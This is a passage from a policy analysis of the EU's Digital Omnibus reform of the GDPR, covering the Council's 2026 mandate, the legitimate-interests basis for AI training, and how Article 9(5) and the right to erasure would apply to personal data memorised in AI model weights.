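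### From the first draft to the October mandate

Negotiators kept the rule on sensitive data but dropped several other proposals. The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person. The first compromise text dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, which welcomed the removal. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

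The Commission proposed an Article 88c that would let developers rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for AI training. Member states in the Council rejected it in mid-April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A compromise text of 3 September brought back a provision on legitimate interests, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, and it is now Article 88bis of the Council's mandate.

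Member states had expected to agree on a mandate in June, but the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven others asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. They agreed on 21 October, under the Irish presidency. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and describes German complaints about the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

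The mandate is only the Council's opening position. The Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the three institutions can't start negotiating a final text until then. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026 that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The AI part of the package became law in about eight months, but the data part has already taken longer and divides governments more. The European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, had asked for all such packages to be finished by the end of 2026, a deadline this one will miss.

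### Arguments over the reform

The strongest opposition to the mandate comes from noyb. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems calls Article 88bis "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that the article would automatically put AI companies' commercial interests above people's rights, even for people who have never used their products and for data from decades ago. It says the Council's references to the right to object and to technical safeguards change nothing, because those rules already apply. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data.

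On Cornelißen's milder reading of the same article, the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f) would still apply, and so would the right to object, whatever the legal basis of the AI processing. The two readings differ on how far the balance would shift towards companies, but Article 21 would remain in place under both. Marta could therefore still object to the company's use of her address and demand erasure on that ground. But she, or an authority acting on its own initiative, would find it harder to argue that the company trained unlawfully.

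In one respect, the Commission's draft would have protected people better than Article 21 of the GDPR does. Its recitals listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards for people whose data developers use, whereas Article 21 lets a company refuse if it shows compelling grounds. But an unconditional right would also produce more valid requests, and so more edits for any developer that relies on unlearning.

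Latvia raised a different objection in comments that the Council of the EU circulated. It argued that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply however an organisation stores data. The EDPB's 2025 enforcement action shows the problem. A hospital that can't easily remove a health record from its back-ups would get no relief from Article 9(5), while an AI developer with the same record in its weights would. An organisation could even have lighter duties because it chose a system that is harder to edit.

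Business groups support the omnibus but not every draft of it, and they mostly want a broader reform. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) asks the Council to reduce duplication between the GDPR, the AI Act and sector-specific laws. More than 30 European and national associations signed the appeal that preceded the June delay, and AAVIT, a Czech technology association, welcomed the extra time.

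Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, criticises the Council from the same side. It argues that the spring compromise moved much of the reform from binding articles into recitals and EDPB guidance, while giving the EDPB more to do, and that changing the text without changing enforcement would achieve little. The October mandate partly addresses the first criticism by putting legitimate interests back in an article. The second seems right for erasure. A developer that wants to know whether a filter is enough needs authorities to apply the same test in every country, and authorities in 27 countries could interpret a new phrase such as "manifestly disproportionate" differently.

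The think tank CERRE advises developers to deal with personal data before training. Article 9(5) broadly follows this advice, because developers can use its exception only if they have already tried to avoid sensitive data. But a rule that excuses developers afterwards gives them less reason to act before training, unless authorities strictly check their earlier efforts to avoid sensitive data.

### Relief for sensitive data only

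Suppose the company's model has memorised both Marta's old address and a medical detail from someone else's forum post. The medical detail is sensitive data, so under Article 9(5) the company might be able to leave it in the weights and filter it from the model's outputs. The address is ordinary data, which Article 9 doesn't cover, and Article 17 has no exception for erasure that takes too much effort. The person whose medical detail was memorised would therefore get weaker protection than Marta, even though its disclosure would be more harmful.

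The relief doesn't cover Marta's conviction either, because it comes under Article 10. The June draft would amend Articles 9, 12, 13 and 22 but leave Articles 10, 17 and 21 as they are. The reform would not affect her claim that the company processed the court report unlawfully.

This is partly because Article 9(5) solves a different problem. Developers can already rely on legitimate interests for ordinary data, but processing sensitive data is prohibited by default, so the Commission needed an exception to make web-scale training lawful. The CJEU solved a similar problem for search engines in *GC and Others*, and the June draft's recital follows that judgment by referring to the developer's capabilities, including its technical ones.

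If Article 9(5) only lifts the prohibition on holding the medical detail, it gives less relief than it seems to, because the person could still object under Article 21 and demand erasure under Article 17. The recitals on legitimate interests support this reading, since they state that the GDPR's other requirements continue to apply.

A developer would argue instead that Article 9(5) is the more specific rule, because it sets out what a company should do when it finds sensitive data in its model. Lawmakers would have little reason to accept filtering when the company finds the data itself but forbid filtering when the person concerned points it out. The developer could then extend the argument to ordinary data, because if filtering is enough for a diagnosis, it should be enough for an old address.

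Lawyers can argue against this extension just as easily. They can say that lawmakers who wrote an exception for sensitive data and left Article 17 unchanged wanted no exception for anything else. The CJEU also interprets exceptions to data protection rights narrowly. The Parliament and the Council could settle the question by adding one sentence that states whether Article 9(5) limits the right to erasure, and for which data.

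Filtering only the sensitive data would also do little for a model that degrades with each edit. In the illustrative scenario, the developer receives 2,820 valid requests a year. If a tenth of them concerned sensitive data and the developer filtered those, it would still have to make 2,538 edits. The loss it could accept per edit, for a total of 5% a year, would rise only from 0.0018% to

$$1 - 0.95^{1/2538} \approx 0.0020\%$$

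A tenth is an invented share, but Google's record suggests that many requests would concern people's legal history, which the reform would not cover.

### If the reform passes

Article 9(5) would help developers most with data they didn't want and can't easily remove. A company could filter the forum user's diagnosis, record why erasure would be manifestly disproportionate and keep testing the filter. If authorities accept Article 9(5) as an answer to an erasure request, the company would no longer have to choose between damaging its model and admitting a breach.

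The developer would still have to show that the effort is disproportionate, and the test in the drafts is based on effort, not damage to the model. An approximate edit of one record takes little effort but may slightly harm the whole model. The developer would have to argue that removing the record without such harm means re-engineering the model. That argument is reasonable after thousands of requests but weak for a company that gets five a year.

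The argument that retraining is disproportionate would also weaken with every planned training run. Leaving the diagnosis out of the next dataset takes almost no effort, so an authority could accept the filter only until that run. The largest developers might even struggle to show that a run dedicated to erasure is manifestly disproportionate, if it costs a small percentage of what they spend on computing.

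The exception would help a developer much less if it publishes its model's weights. Article 9(5) requires the developer to stop third parties from getting the data, and a filter can't do that once people can download the model. The exception therefore suits a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. A company that wants to publish a model would need to remove the sensitive data first.

The wording of the recitals would have a wider effect because it describes personal data as something a model may retain or memorise. If lawmakers adopt the recitals, the Hamburg authority's view that language models store no personal data will be difficult to maintain, even for ordinary data. Many developers would no longer be able to argue that their models contain nothing to erase, although developers would have an excuse for leaving some data in the weights.

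Another change in the June draft could help developers whose models are degraded by unlearning. A company could refuse a request as excessive if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, for example by sending many similar requests solely to harm the company. That would cover an attacker who tries to damage a model by forcing repeated edits. The company could not use this ground to refuse a thousand people with genuine complaints, because it would have to show that each of them had an abusive intention.

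### If the reform fails

The GDPR would stay as it is, and the answer to a request would still depend on which authority handles it. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining is disproportionate, and the Hamburg authority doesn't require changes to the weights. Another authority could read Article 17 literally and order the company to withdraw a model that contains Marta's data. A developer with its European headquarters in Ireland would deal mainly with the Data Protection Commission, but other authorities can object to the Commission's draft decisions, and the EDPB then settles the dispute.

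The prohibition on processing sensitive data would still threaten all web-scale training. Developers would have to rely on courts extending the reasoning of *GC and Others* from search engines to chatbots.

A developer whose models degrade under unlearning would be safest following the schedule set out for Marta. It should also record the utility loss it measured after each batch of edits. This would not excuse the developer under Article 17, but an authority must take such circumstances into account before choosing a sanction, and *Land Hessen* allows the authority not to impose one.

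### If the Court of Justice rules first

A national court can ask the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR. The question could arise in Marta's own lawsuit or in a developer's challenge to an authority's order. These references typically take well over a year, so one sent in December 2026 would probably lead to a judgment in 2028. If the negotiators move quickly after February, the reform may well come first, unless a suitable case is already on its way to the CJEU.

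The Court could hold that a model which gives out Marta's address contains her personal data, and that Article 17 requires the company to erase that data, however great the burden. Unlearning would then help only if the company could prove that it had removed the data, and no available test can prove this. Most developers would have to withdraw the affected model or replace it with a retrained one. They would have a strong incentive to train new models often, retire old ones quickly and filter personal data out of their training text.

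The Court could also hold that the right to erasure must be proportionate, as it is for search engines, and that effective suppression is enough where retraining would be excessive. This would go further than Article 9(5), because it would cover addresses and perhaps convictions as well as diagnoses. Developers would then have little reason to make thousands of risky edits, and disputes would instead be about whether their filters work.

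Either judgment would normally apply to what companies have already done, because the Court explains what the law has meant since it took effect. A developer that had relied on filters for years could face claims for that whole period. Lawmakers could change the GDPR afterwards, as long as they respect the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If they had already adopted Article 9(5), the Court would have to decide whether that article limits Article 17, and it could read the new exception as narrowly as it has read the existing ones.
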